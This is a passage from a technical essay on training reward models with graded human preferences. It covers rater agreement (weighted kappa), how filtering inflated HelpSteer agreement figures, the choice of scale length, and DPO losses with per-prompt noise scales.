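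The error counts also don't fit the main table. They imply that the symmetric model got 90.6% of the tasks right, but the table gives it an average of 84.3%. The unequal sizes of the categories explain only part of the gap. The model's scores on Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety imply about 220 errors, which leaves some 60 for the 1,431 Reasoning tasks. That is far too few for a Reasoning score of 80.4%. The appendix may have used a different saved version of the model.

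The training set-up may also have favoured the ordinal losses. Afsharrad and colleagues tuned the strength of the threshold penalty for each model and dataset, but they describe no search over margins, weights or soft labels. They trained for eight passes through the data, whereas Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass made Bradley-Terry models overfit. Afsharrad and colleagues kept the saved version with the best validation accuracy, which should limit the effect of any overfitting.

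### What one or two points can support

A benchmark score is an estimate from a finite set of tasks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses a standard formula for its uncertainty, in which a score $S$ on $N$ tasks has a 95% confidence interval of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$$

This gives an uncertainty of about one point either way for a score of 92% on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, and about 3.5 points for a score of 82% on Chat-Hard's 456 tasks. Two reward models tested on the same tasks share much of this error, so the gap between them can be somewhat more reliable than either score. But Meta calls its intervals a lower bound, because the choice of tasks is only one source of variation, and variation between training runs doesn't cancel when two models are compared.

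The Mistral and Zephyr scores suggest that a single run varies with a standard deviation of about 2 points, including any real difference between the two starting models. If so, detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five takes about 16 runs with each loss, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes more than 60. Averaging over six models reduces the noise, but the standard error of a difference between two losses is still about 1.2 points. The symmetric loss leads the best hand-set loss by 1.0 points on RM-Bench and 1.8 on RewardBench, both less than two standard errors. It leads soft labels by 3.9 and 4.7 points, both more than three standard errors.

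It beat the scaled loss in all six settings on RM-Bench, and on RewardBench it beat the margin loss in five settings and tied in the sixth. A small real advantage over those losses is therefore plausible. These results don't show that grades beat the plain loss. The main evidence for that is the 1.2-point difference in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Other choices, such as the training data and the starting model, matter more than the loss. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter starting model with the scaled loss on different data. Its RM-Bench score was 73.5% with only the code pairs, 82.4% with only the multilingual pairs, and 78.5% with all the subsets combined. Training it on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data gave 77.3%. Their earlier top model was trained on those same HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons but built from a previous version of the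 language model, and it scored 70.7%.

A reward model that ranks responses more accurately also does not always produce a better assistant. Wang and colleagues used three of these reward models to train the same assistant, which started with an Arena Hard score of 62.4, by reinforcement learning. The multilingual reward model was the best of the three on RM-Bench, at 82.4%, and raised the assistant's score to 69.8. The English one, at 79.9%, raised it to 87.0. The earlier top model, at 70.7%, raised it to 80.7, which was 10.9 points higher than with the multilingual model.

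The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since each reward model came with its own set of training prompts. The English reward model also favours long answers. When the wrong response was the longer one, its accuracy on concise correct responses fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. RM-Bench penalises this bias towards length, but the Arena Hard judge is itself a language model and may reward it.

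## How far raters agree on grades

Grades improve benchmark results only slightly, perhaps partly because they are noisy. If one rater says "much better" where another would have said "slightly better", that chance difference affects the reward model's scores through the loss. Published weighted kappas for agreement on grades range from 0.27 to 0.89, and much of that range comes from how developers processed the votes before measuring agreement.

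### Weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs that two raters grade identically. But it counts "slightly better" against "better" as just as bad a mismatch as two opposite verdicts of "much better", and it gives credit for agreement by luck. Weighted kappa corrects both faults. The quadratic version, which the HelpSteer papers use, is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

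$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two raters' codes for the same pair. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference over all combinations of one rater's codes with the other's, regardless of which pairs the codes belong to. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two raters grade four pairs with HelpSteer's codes:

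| Pair | First rater | Second rater | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The observed average squared difference is 5/4, or 1.25. Across all 16 possible pairings of a grade from one list with a grade from the other, the average is 6.25, so kappa is 1 − 1.25/6.25 = 0.80. That is a high value for two raters who gave the same grade only half the time and named different winners on pair 2. If the second rater had coded pair 2 as 3 instead of 1, the raters would have had just as many exact matches, but kappa would have fallen to 0.48.

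Correcting for chance can matter a great deal. In one check of the test material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of the items. Both had put nearly every item in the same category, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, and unweighted kappa was −0.010.

### Raters who share the same values

Raters with the same values can give different grades because their judgements are noisy. In the threshold model from before, with a gap of 1 in A's favour and thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, two raters who share values and boundaries and differ only by random noise give the same grade 19% of the time (the sum of the squared grade probabilities). Their grades are within one step of each other 53% of the time, and they name opposite winners 23% of the time. So if one rater says "A is better" and another says "B is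 slightly better", that is weak evidence that they want different things.

Kappa also depends on which pairs are rated. When raters are interchangeable, the quadratic version equals the share of the variance in the codes that comes from real differences between pairs. If half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 1 in A's favour and half have a gap of 1 in B's, the two raters just described have a kappa of 0.25. If the gaps are 3 instead, their kappa is 0.81. If every pair had a gap of 1 in A's favour, kappa would be zero, because all the variation would be noise.

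*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the same effect. Its human annotators agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality, and limiting the comparison to one strong, one middling and one weak system raised agreement substantially. Kappa also depends on how a team counts ties. Comparing kappas across datasets is therefore a poor way to judge which raters were more careful.

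### What filtering did to HelpSteer's figures

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Scale AI had three to five raters judge each pair independently. Fewer than a tenth of the pairs had under three usable votes, because raters skipped them or rejected both responses. Wang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest votes still differed by more than 2. For example, a pair with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be removed because its three closest votes, −1, 2 and 3, differ by as much as 4.

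| Votes counted | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| Three closest votes, without wide spreads | 0.843 |
| The same, without averages of 0 | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues call the first figure moderate and the other two strong, and they conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. But removing outliers would raise kappa for any votes, even random ones. If three raters per pair picked one of the six grades at random without reading the responses, the spread rule would remove 72% of their pairs, and kappa among the rest would be 0.83. Dropping pairs with an average of zero would raise it to 0.86. Both values are within about 0.02 of the corresponding published figures.

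The small share of dropped pairs doesn't prove much either, because it depends on how many raters saw each pair. With five votes, the spread rule can never remove a pair, because at least three votes must favour the same response and the codes 1, 2 and 3 span only two. Votes of 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3 therefore enter the data as a unanimous "much better", although two of the five raters said the other response was much better. If raters guessed at random, the rule would drop 72% of pairs with three raters, a third with four and none with five.

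The raw kappa of 0.489 is the right measure of agreement among HelpSteer2's raters, since guessers would score zero on it. Raters don't need conflicting values to produce this kappa. In the threshold model above, identical raters reach 0.49 when the gaps are about 1.65 in either direction, which corresponds to an 84% win rate. Filtering out pairs with wide disagreement may still help training, since reward models did worse when Wang and colleagues kept those pairs, but the filtered data can't show how much the raters agreed.

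HelpSteer3-Preference used almost the same procedure, and Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for it. They credit this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filter together. Their table lists 0.878 for HelpSteer2, but the HelpSteer3 figure apparently includes the pairs that average zero and the HelpSteer2 figure leaves them out. With those pairs included, the HelpSteer2 figure is 0.843. Some of the increase from 0.843 to 0.890 reflects the wider spread of HelpSteer3's grades, which have a standard deviation of 1.95, against 1.72 for HelpSteer2.

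The spread of grades also accounts for the difference within HelpSteer3, where kappa is 0.896 on general prompts and 0.857 on multilingual ones. Kappa and the standard deviation of the averaged grades imply that the three votes left on a pair after filtering typically have a variance a little under 0.5 in both subsets. The remaining multilingual raters therefore disagreed no more than the others, but their grades lay closer to zero, and a smaller spread lowers kappa even when raters disagree by the same amount.

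### Two vendors

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the milder multilingual grades: the training that Scale AI gave its raters and easier prompts for Translated's raters. The multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared before April 2023. Chatbots were weaker then, so users may have asked simpler questions, on which different models give similar answers.

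The other datasets count against both explanations:

| Data | Source of prompts | Company managing raters | Where the grades peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | WildChat | Scale AI | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | ShareGPT | Translated | Near 0 |

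If Scale AI's training alone produced strong grades, HelpSteer2-Preference should also peak near ±2. If ShareGPT's prompts alone produced mild grades, the code grades should peak near zero. Both explanations could be partly right, with Scale AI changing its training between the two projects, or code may be a special case because a program often either works or fails. A direct test would have both companies grade the same few hundred pairs, but the HelpSteer3 paper describes no such overlap.

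Averaging also contributes to the peaks at ±2. If three raters prefer the same response and each choose its grade at random, 19 of the 27 possible combinations have an average that rounds to 2. But averaging can't explain why the two companies' grades differ.

### An audit that the filter decided in advance

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong grades are more reproducible than weak ones. Using 2,476 prompts from HelpSteer3, they set aside one rater's vote for each pair of responses with at least three votes. If the remaining raters all preferred the same response, the researchers averaged the strength of those raters' grades and checked whether the rater they had set aside also preferred it.

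| Average strength of the other raters | Held-out votes | Held-out rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The strongest group beat the weakest by 3.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.98 to 4.32. In the training data, which had 57,566 votes, the gap was 4.2 points. Khorasani and colleagues take this as evidence that strength labels are relevant.

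But the filter guarantees the 100% figures. If two raters favour A with an average strength above 1.5, at least one of them chose 2 or 3. A third rater who favoured B would be at least three codes away from that vote, and the filter would remove the pair. Dissent can survive only when one rater chooses "slightly better" for one response and the other two choose "slightly better" for the other.

The counts fit this. An agreement rate of 96.35% on 3,236 votes means 118 dissents. A split pair contributes one vote to the audit, because setting aside either of the two agreeing raters leaves two raters who disagree. A unanimous pair contributes three votes, so the 7,047 agreeing votes come from 2,349 unanimous pairs. Adding the 118 split pairs gives 2,467, the number of pairs Khorasani and colleagues report.

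Three random guessers per pair, put through the same filter, would agree 90%, 100% and 100% of the time across the same three rows. Agreement would therefore rise with strength even if the grades meant nothing. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their 100% figures hold only where the other raters already agreed, and that the audit doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced or that confidence is calibrated. Those warnings don't go far enough, because the filter removes the cases that could have contradicted the hypothesis, so the audit needs data that keeps every vote.

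### Agreement when every vote counts

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual votes behind two datasets. The first, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could call a tie or prefer one response slightly or significantly. The second, HelpSteer2, includes roughly 2,000 pairs that its makers had left out because of high disagreement. For HelpSteer2, the team derived each rater's preference from their helpfulness scores for the two responses, counting a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

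Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about the winner, with at least one feeling strongly, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater significantly preferred the first response and another significantly preferred the second. Many of these conflicts come from taste in matters such as length and format, so noise around a shared opinion can't explain all the disagreement. Both kappas are below HelpSteer2-Preference's 0.489, which also uses every vote, but the three figures come from different scales and different sets of pairs, so they can't be used to rank the groups of raters.

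Agreement broken down by grade is harder to find. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of it, which compares people's choices with their own earlier ones. Participants chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. The five options ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their first choices.

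| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

About 18% of judgements in the full study were ties, so an unrelated repeat verdict would match the first about 41% of the time. Repeat verdicts matched more often than that for both grades, and more often for "much better" than for "slightly better", as the threshold model predicts. However, the 15-point difference between the grades has a standard error of about 11, even before allowing for all the judgements coming from ten people. More strikingly, people who had called one answer much better failed to prefer it again a quarter of the time. They were repeating their own judgements, so differences in values between people can't explain this, unless their tastes changed in the three days between judgements.

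The team then trained and tested its reward model on only the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 821 judgements. Meta made the same choice for Llama 3. This choice discards some useful information, because a slight preference that holds up 59% of the time is still a label of some value, though a weak one.

Kaufmann and colleagues tried a different remedy on MultiPref. Because one person's "clear" may be another's "slight", their method compared each rater's stated strengths only with that rater's other grades. This removes differences in how people use the words, but the gain over the plain loss was still too small to be significant. They call self-reported strength "inherently noisy", and the repeat test above supports this. Correcting for differences between raters would not remove the noise within each rater's own grades.

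### Comparing and rating

A developer might skip comparisons and ask raters to score each response separately. The most closely matched test of the two methods used paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. The paintings were in three categories, with five experts assigned to each. Each expert scored every painting in the category from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of paintings on each quality, with ties allowed.

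| Measure (1 is best) | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Match between the rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Success at separating high, medium and low quality | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Each expert's match with the panel's ranking | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Comparisons had a higher Kendall's W than ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Each painting had one rating per quality from each expert but took part in about 24 comparisons, so the two methods didn't take equal effort. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they equalise the number of judgements. The advantage tended to be larger on the more subjective qualities, which is encouraging for collecting opinions about prose.

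In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators scored professional work against a rubric, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion were ties. Direct comparisons separated the work more often, but annotators matched the consensus of the others only 66.2% of the time (confidence interval 61.8% to 70.7%).

These results favour asking which of two responses is better. They don't show that raters agree on how much better it is, because Zhao and colleagues' experts didn't grade the strength of their preferences. Comparisons also give only an order, so they don't show whether the whole set is good or bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore tied the scale to paintings on which the ratings agreed closely. When they removed those fixed points, the average difference between the results of two methods for turning comparisons into scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 on the five-point scale.

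### How many raters

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect one vote on each of many pairs or many votes on each of a few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice using datasets on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. They created two artificial models, one worse than the other, and looked for the fewest human labels needed to tell the models apart reliably.

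The number of labels and raters needed depended on the measure. On the toxicity data, testing whether a model matches the majority label took 2,500 labels, with one rater per comment. Total variation, which measures how far the model's predicted shares of each label are from the raters' shares, took 1,000 labels, with 120 raters per comment. For every dataset, at least one measure worked with 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise these results in *Building better AI benchmarks*, warning that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

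At 120 labels per comment, however, one thousand labels cover only about eight comments, and eight prompts would hardly represent what people ask an assistant. The simulation also treats labels as unordered categories, and the team did not check its results by collecting new data. Ordered grades should need fewer raters, since a threshold model describes all seven grades with one gap and a shared set of boundaries. Treating raters as interchangeable, on the other hand, underestimates the number needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked raters' habits across items, and the best number of raters for the toxicity data rose from 9 to 20.

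*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice each.

This suggests splitting a reward model's labeling budget between training and checking predicted grades. Training on the winner alone resembles the majority-label test, so extra pairs are probably worth more than extra votes. Checking predicted grades requires many votes per pair. If 12% of people would call A "much better", three raters estimate that share with a standard error of 19 points, and it takes about 42 raters to bring the error down to 5. HelpSteer's three to five raters seem to be more than training on the winner needs, and they are far too few for checking grades. They serve to identify outlying votes so that the developer can discard them.

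### Fewer levels

If raters can't reproduce fine grades, one remedy is to offer fewer grades or merge them afterwards. Merging always raises the rate of exact agreement, because it turns some disagreements into matches. But it also discards information, and we can use the threshold model to calculate how much. The last column of this table shows how many judgements are needed to estimate the same gap of 1 as precisely as 100 seven-grade judgements would.

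| Scale | Two raters give the same answer | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven grades | 19% | 100 |
| Five, with "better" and "much better" merged | 26% | 104 |
| Three: A, no preference, B | 46% | 128 |
| Two: A or B | 61% | 162 |

Finer grades lower exact agreement between raters but carry more information, so a low rate of exact agreement is a poor reason to drop grades. Merging the top two grades loses almost no information, while dropping preference strength altogether loses a good deal.

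The calculation assumes that every rater uses the same, known boundaries, which the HelpSteer3 data puts in doubt. Suppose a second rater perceives the same gap with the same noise but sets each boundary twice as far out. That rater would call A "better" or "much better" 12% of the time, compared with 38% for the first rater. If they only had to pick a winner, both raters would choose A 73% of the time.

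The experiments on scale length concern ratings of single responses, not grades for how much better one response is than another. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used DPO to make a language model less toxic, with toxicity labels on scales of different lengths. The effect was −0.242 with five points, −0.225 with three and −0.198 with two, so the five-point scale did best. The paper reports p-values of about 0.014 for both five points against three and five against two, although the second difference is more than twice the first, so the exact significance deserves some caution. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on three scales, and their scores matched those of language models best on the scale from 0 to 5.

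The most defensible scale for comparisons probably has two strengths, slight and clear, on each side. It keeps nearly all the information in the calculation above, and the small repeat test suggests that raters can tell the two apart. A developer who already has three strengths can merge the top two for training but keep the original votes, since nobody can recover a grade from a dataset that stores only the winner. Developers can also keep the votes that a filter removes. HelpSteer2's raw kappa is informative only because Wang and colleagues computed it before filtering.

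## Telling a large difference from a clear one

A rater who says "much better" may have seen a large difference in quality, or a small one they are sure about. If two answers are identical except that one misspells a word, nearly everyone will pick the correct spelling, but few would think that answer much better. Readers comparing two poems, by contrast, may each find one far better than the other but split three to one over which.

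The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a large difference from a clear one because it uses the same noise scale for every prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general model, with the scale set to 1. Khorasani and colleagues instead let the scale vary by prompt. Win rates still determine only the true gap divided by the scale, however many raters vote. If all prompts share a scale, its value only sets the units and gaps are comparable across prompts, but if scales differ, a score gap of 2 can represent a large difference on one prompt and a small one on another.

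### What grades add

Grades can separate the two cases only if raters use the words in a particular way. The table applies the threshold model from earlier, with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side, under two assumptions. In the first, the boundaries are fixed amounts of quality. In the second, they are proportional to the noise, so that "much better" means a gap of at least three noise scales.

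| Pair | Gap | Noise scale | Raters who would pick A | Say "A is much better", fixed boundaries | Say "A is much better", boundaries that follow the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small but obvious | 1 | 0.2 | 99% | 0% | 88% |
| Large and obvious | 5 | 1 | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Large but contested | 5 | 5 | 73% | 60% | 12% |

With fixed boundaries, the grades distinguish the small obvious difference from the large one, although the win rates are identical. If the boundaries scale with the noise, the grades depend on the same ratio as the win rates and can't separate the two pairs. Khorasani and colleagues similarly point out that, in an exact model of grades, boundaries that vary freely between prompts can compensate for any change in the noise scale. They acknowledge that their audit of held-out raters can't show which assumption is right, because a larger gap and a smaller noise scale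 both raise agreement.

Even with fixed boundaries, a few votes provide little information about the noise scale. In the running example, three raters call A slightly better and one calls B much better. With a noise scale of 1, the best-fitting gap is 0.29 in A's favour. With a noise scale of 2, it is 0.12 in B's favour, because a lone strong objection is less surprising when judgements vary widely. The four votes are only about 1.3 times as likely under the first scale as under the second, which is weak evidence for the first, yet the choice of scale determines which response gets the higher score.

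### Margins in units of quality or units of noise

Khorasani and colleagues built both meanings of a grade into DPO. With $s$ the winner's lead, $m$ the margin for the grade and $b$ the prompt's noise scale, their two losses are

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-m}{b}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{b}-m\right)$$

The loss on the left subtracts the margin from the lead and then divides by the scale. A "much better" label therefore requires a lead of 3 on every prompt, and the scale only affects how sharply the loss changes near that lead. The loss on the right divides only the lead by the scale, so the required lead is 3 times the scale. On a prompt with little noise, the scale is small and a small lead is enough, which is appropriate if "much better" means "clearly better".

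The table shows how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. The difference is large for a "much better" pair whose winner already scores 3 points higher.

| Noise scale of the prompt | Margin in units of quality | Margin in units of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

For this pair, the loss with the margin in units of quality produces a gradient about ten times as large as the other loss does on a low-noise prompt, but a smaller one on a noisy prompt.

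The experiments don't show whether margins in units of quality or in units of noise work better. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, margins in units of quality did slightly better on a set of 400 test prompts, and margins in units of noise did slightly better on a separate set of 800. With an eight-billion-parameter model, margins in units of quality did better on both sets, but the two versions took their noise scales from different preliminary models, which may have affected the result.

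### When known margins fix the scale

Khorasani and colleagues also prove when margins can determine a prompt's noise scale. Let $t = (s-m)/b$ be the quantity inside the loss on the left. If every $t$ and every margin for a prompt is known, these values uniquely determine the scale and the gaps, unless each response can be given a number such that every margin equals the winner's number minus the loser's.

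Suppose response A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2, and the corresponding values of $t$ are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If the noise scale is 2, the gaps must be 1, 2 and 3, and if it is 4, they must be 1, 3 and 4. Both sets are possible, because in each the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C. These values therefore don't determine the scale.

Now change the third margin from 2 to 3, and let the values of $t$ be 0, 0.5 and 0. A scale of 2 again gives gaps of 1, 2 and 3. A scale of 4 would give 1, 3 and 3, which is impossible, since 1 plus 3 isn't 3. In general,

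$$b = -\frac{m_{AB} + m_{BC} - m_{AC}}{t_{AB} + t_{BC} - t_{AC}}$$

The scale can be recovered only when the margins don't add up as real gaps must, or when the same pair is compared twice with two different grades. In the second case, the gap is the same both times, so subtracting one $t$ from the other removes it.

Real data almost never meet this condition. After Khorasani and colleagues remove ties, HelpSteer2 has 6,765 training prompts, all but one with a single pair of responses, and none meets the condition. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts meet it. Eleven of these have the same pair graded twice with different strengths, and the other has a loop of comparisons like the one above.

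Collecting more comparisons per prompt would help, but a dataset contains votes, not values of $t$, and estimating $t$ well takes many votes on each pair. The theorem also assumes that margins are fixed amounts of quality. If the margin is in units of noise, then $t = s/b - m$, and adding the known margin back gives only $s/b$, which we can already estimate from win rates. We can therefore use the theorem to measure how noisy a prompt is only if we assume that "much better" means a large difference in quality.

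### A learned scale

Since a single comparison can't determine a prompt's scale, Khorasani and colleagues fit one small neural network to all prompts. It takes a 64-number summary of a prompt and returns a scale between 0.5 and 2. To fit it, they split the prompts into five parts and train five preliminary DPO models with ordinary graded margins, each on four of the parts. They use each model to compute the winners' leads on the part it did not train on. Fitting lowers the scale where the preliminary lead exceeds the margin and raises it where the lead falls short. The scales then stay fixed while the final model trains.

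A lead can fall short of its margin for reasons other than noise among raters. The prompt may be hard for the preliminary model, or the margin may be too large. In an earlier version that learned the scale and the language model together, almost every scale drifted to the upper limit, averaging 1.99, because most leads were below their margins and dividing a shortfall by a larger scale lowers the loss.

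Response length can distort the scale too. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with the same margins, average length and leads per token, and prove that the prompt whose responses vary more in length gets the larger scale. Their final method therefore divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens.

They also tried a more direct approach, training a network to predict the spread of raters' grades for each pair. On held-out prompts, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread. The one-billion-parameter model trained with the network's scales still beat plain DPO in 56.0% of 400 comparisons, compared with 50.5% for graded margins with no scale. A learned scale can evidently improve training even if it doesn't measure how much raters disagree.

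### Results against DPO

For the main test, the eight-billion-parameter models answered 800 HelpSteer3 prompts. A separate reward model from the Skywork series scored each answer, and the higher-scoring answer won. The table gives each method's win rate against plain DPO, counting each tie as half a win.

| Method | Uses grades | Noise scale | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded margin | Yes | Constant | 54.75% | 51.38–58.19 |
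| Graded margin, learned scale | Yes | Learned | 55.81% | 52.38–59.19 |
| Graded margin, divided by length | Yes | Constant | 56.56% | 53.13–60.00 |
| SimPO | No | Constant | 58.94% | 55.56–62.38 |
| Full method | Yes | Learned | 65.31% | 62.00–68.56 |

SimPO, a variant of DPO, scores a response by its log-probability divided by its length, without comparing it to the starting model, and uses the same margin for every pair. It did at least as well as the graded margins with a constant scale, so these results give no evidence that the grades caused the gain.

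The learned scale has better support. The full method won 57.69% of direct comparisons with a constant-scale version. On AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 judged each model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-corrected win rates were 21.62% for the full method, 17.83% for the constant-scale version and 16.39% for plain DPO. On the HelpSteer3 prompts, the full method's answers were slightly shorter than plain DPO's, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain its lead over plain DPO on those prompts.

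The pattern in the table is still odd. Adding a learned scale to the graded margin gained about 1 point, dividing by length gained about 2, and doing both gained more than 10. The two changes may really interact, since length distorts the scale, but the combined gain could also be luck. Each model in the table comes from one training run, all with the same random seed, and the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. On the earlier set of 400 prompts, the constant-scale version had a 62.0% win rate against the same DPO model, more than 5 points higher than on the 800 prompts.

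The judge is another weakness. Any difference in its scores above one millionth counted as a win, so a 65% win rate could come from many improvements too small for a person to notice. The full method also scored 1.8 points higher than plain DPO on average, but nobody has shown how much better a reader would find a response that this judge scores 1.8 points higher.

### Raters who are sure and opposed

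A wide noise scale suggests raters who can't make up their minds. It can equally come from raters who are certain and disagree. To find out why raters split, Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had chosen different winners. They sorted the causes into ten categories, of which these six were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
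|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Raters could disagree about a pair for several reasons. Sorting these reasons into categories takes judgement, and when three members of the team labelled the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (an unweighted kappa of about 0.59). Still, most of the causes are differences in what people want. For example, one rater prefers a 356-word answer on whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and another prefers a 53-word answer.

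Win rates can't distinguish strong disagreement among raters from indifference. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the win rate is 50%, just as it is when nobody sees any difference. Grades can distinguish these cases, because indifferent raters choose ties or slight preferences, while opposed raters choose strong ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models can detect divisive pairs. They trained eight-billion-parameter models, including some that predict each response's rating without using comparisons. On HelpSteer2, one of these rating models scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when most raters saw a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34, nearly as large as when raters agreed.

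Plain Bradley-Terry models did no better, even when trained on every individual vote. This counts against the argument that the plain loss can learn the strength of a preference from how consistently raters choose, because the models should then have given divisive pairs smaller reward gaps than pairs that raters agreed on. But each dataset had only about 10,000 pairs, and a much larger training set might change the result.

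### Reward models with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the response's score as a draw from a normal distribution. The difference between two responses is then also normal, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters judging similar responses alike. During training, it equals the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

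Fixed boundaries turn this difference into grades. A difference under 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. Training fits the predicted share of each grade to the raters' votes. If the means are equal and the standard deviation of the difference is 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 7% significant preferences for each response. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences for each. Several graded votes on a pair therefore give information about the standard deviation as well as the difference in means, provided that raters share the boundaries.

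The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices and its AUROC for identifying divisive pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair that raters agreed on, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Finds divisive pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Finds divisive pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
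| Plain, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Plain, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winner only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted spread of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The graded version matches the plain model's accuracy and finds divisive pairs better than chance. The version trained only on winners is much less accurate. That fits the argument that grades contain information about noise that winner labels lack, but the winner-only model also assumes no correlation between responses and uses a different loss. The best AUROC, 0.648, is modest. The model on the bottom row doesn't need graded comparisons, because it predicts how raters will spread their ratings of a single response from 1 to 5 and flags responses likely to get both extremes.

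These models can help developers screen test material. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts of WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, by how divisive the best models' responses were. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 raised the question of whether the assistant should comply or refuse, and in all 21 the judge preferred the response that complied.

### Comparing preferences with each other

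One way to avoid grades is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. In Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, the labeller sees two pairs, each with a known winner, and says in which pair the winner is further ahead. The weaker pair's gap then becomes the stronger pair's margin:

$$-\ln\sigma(s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}})$$

Training holds $s_{\text{weak}}$ constant in this formula because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. These margins can grow without limit as the gaps grow, so Chittepu and colleagues keep them between 0 and 10 and compute them with a slowly updated copy of the model.

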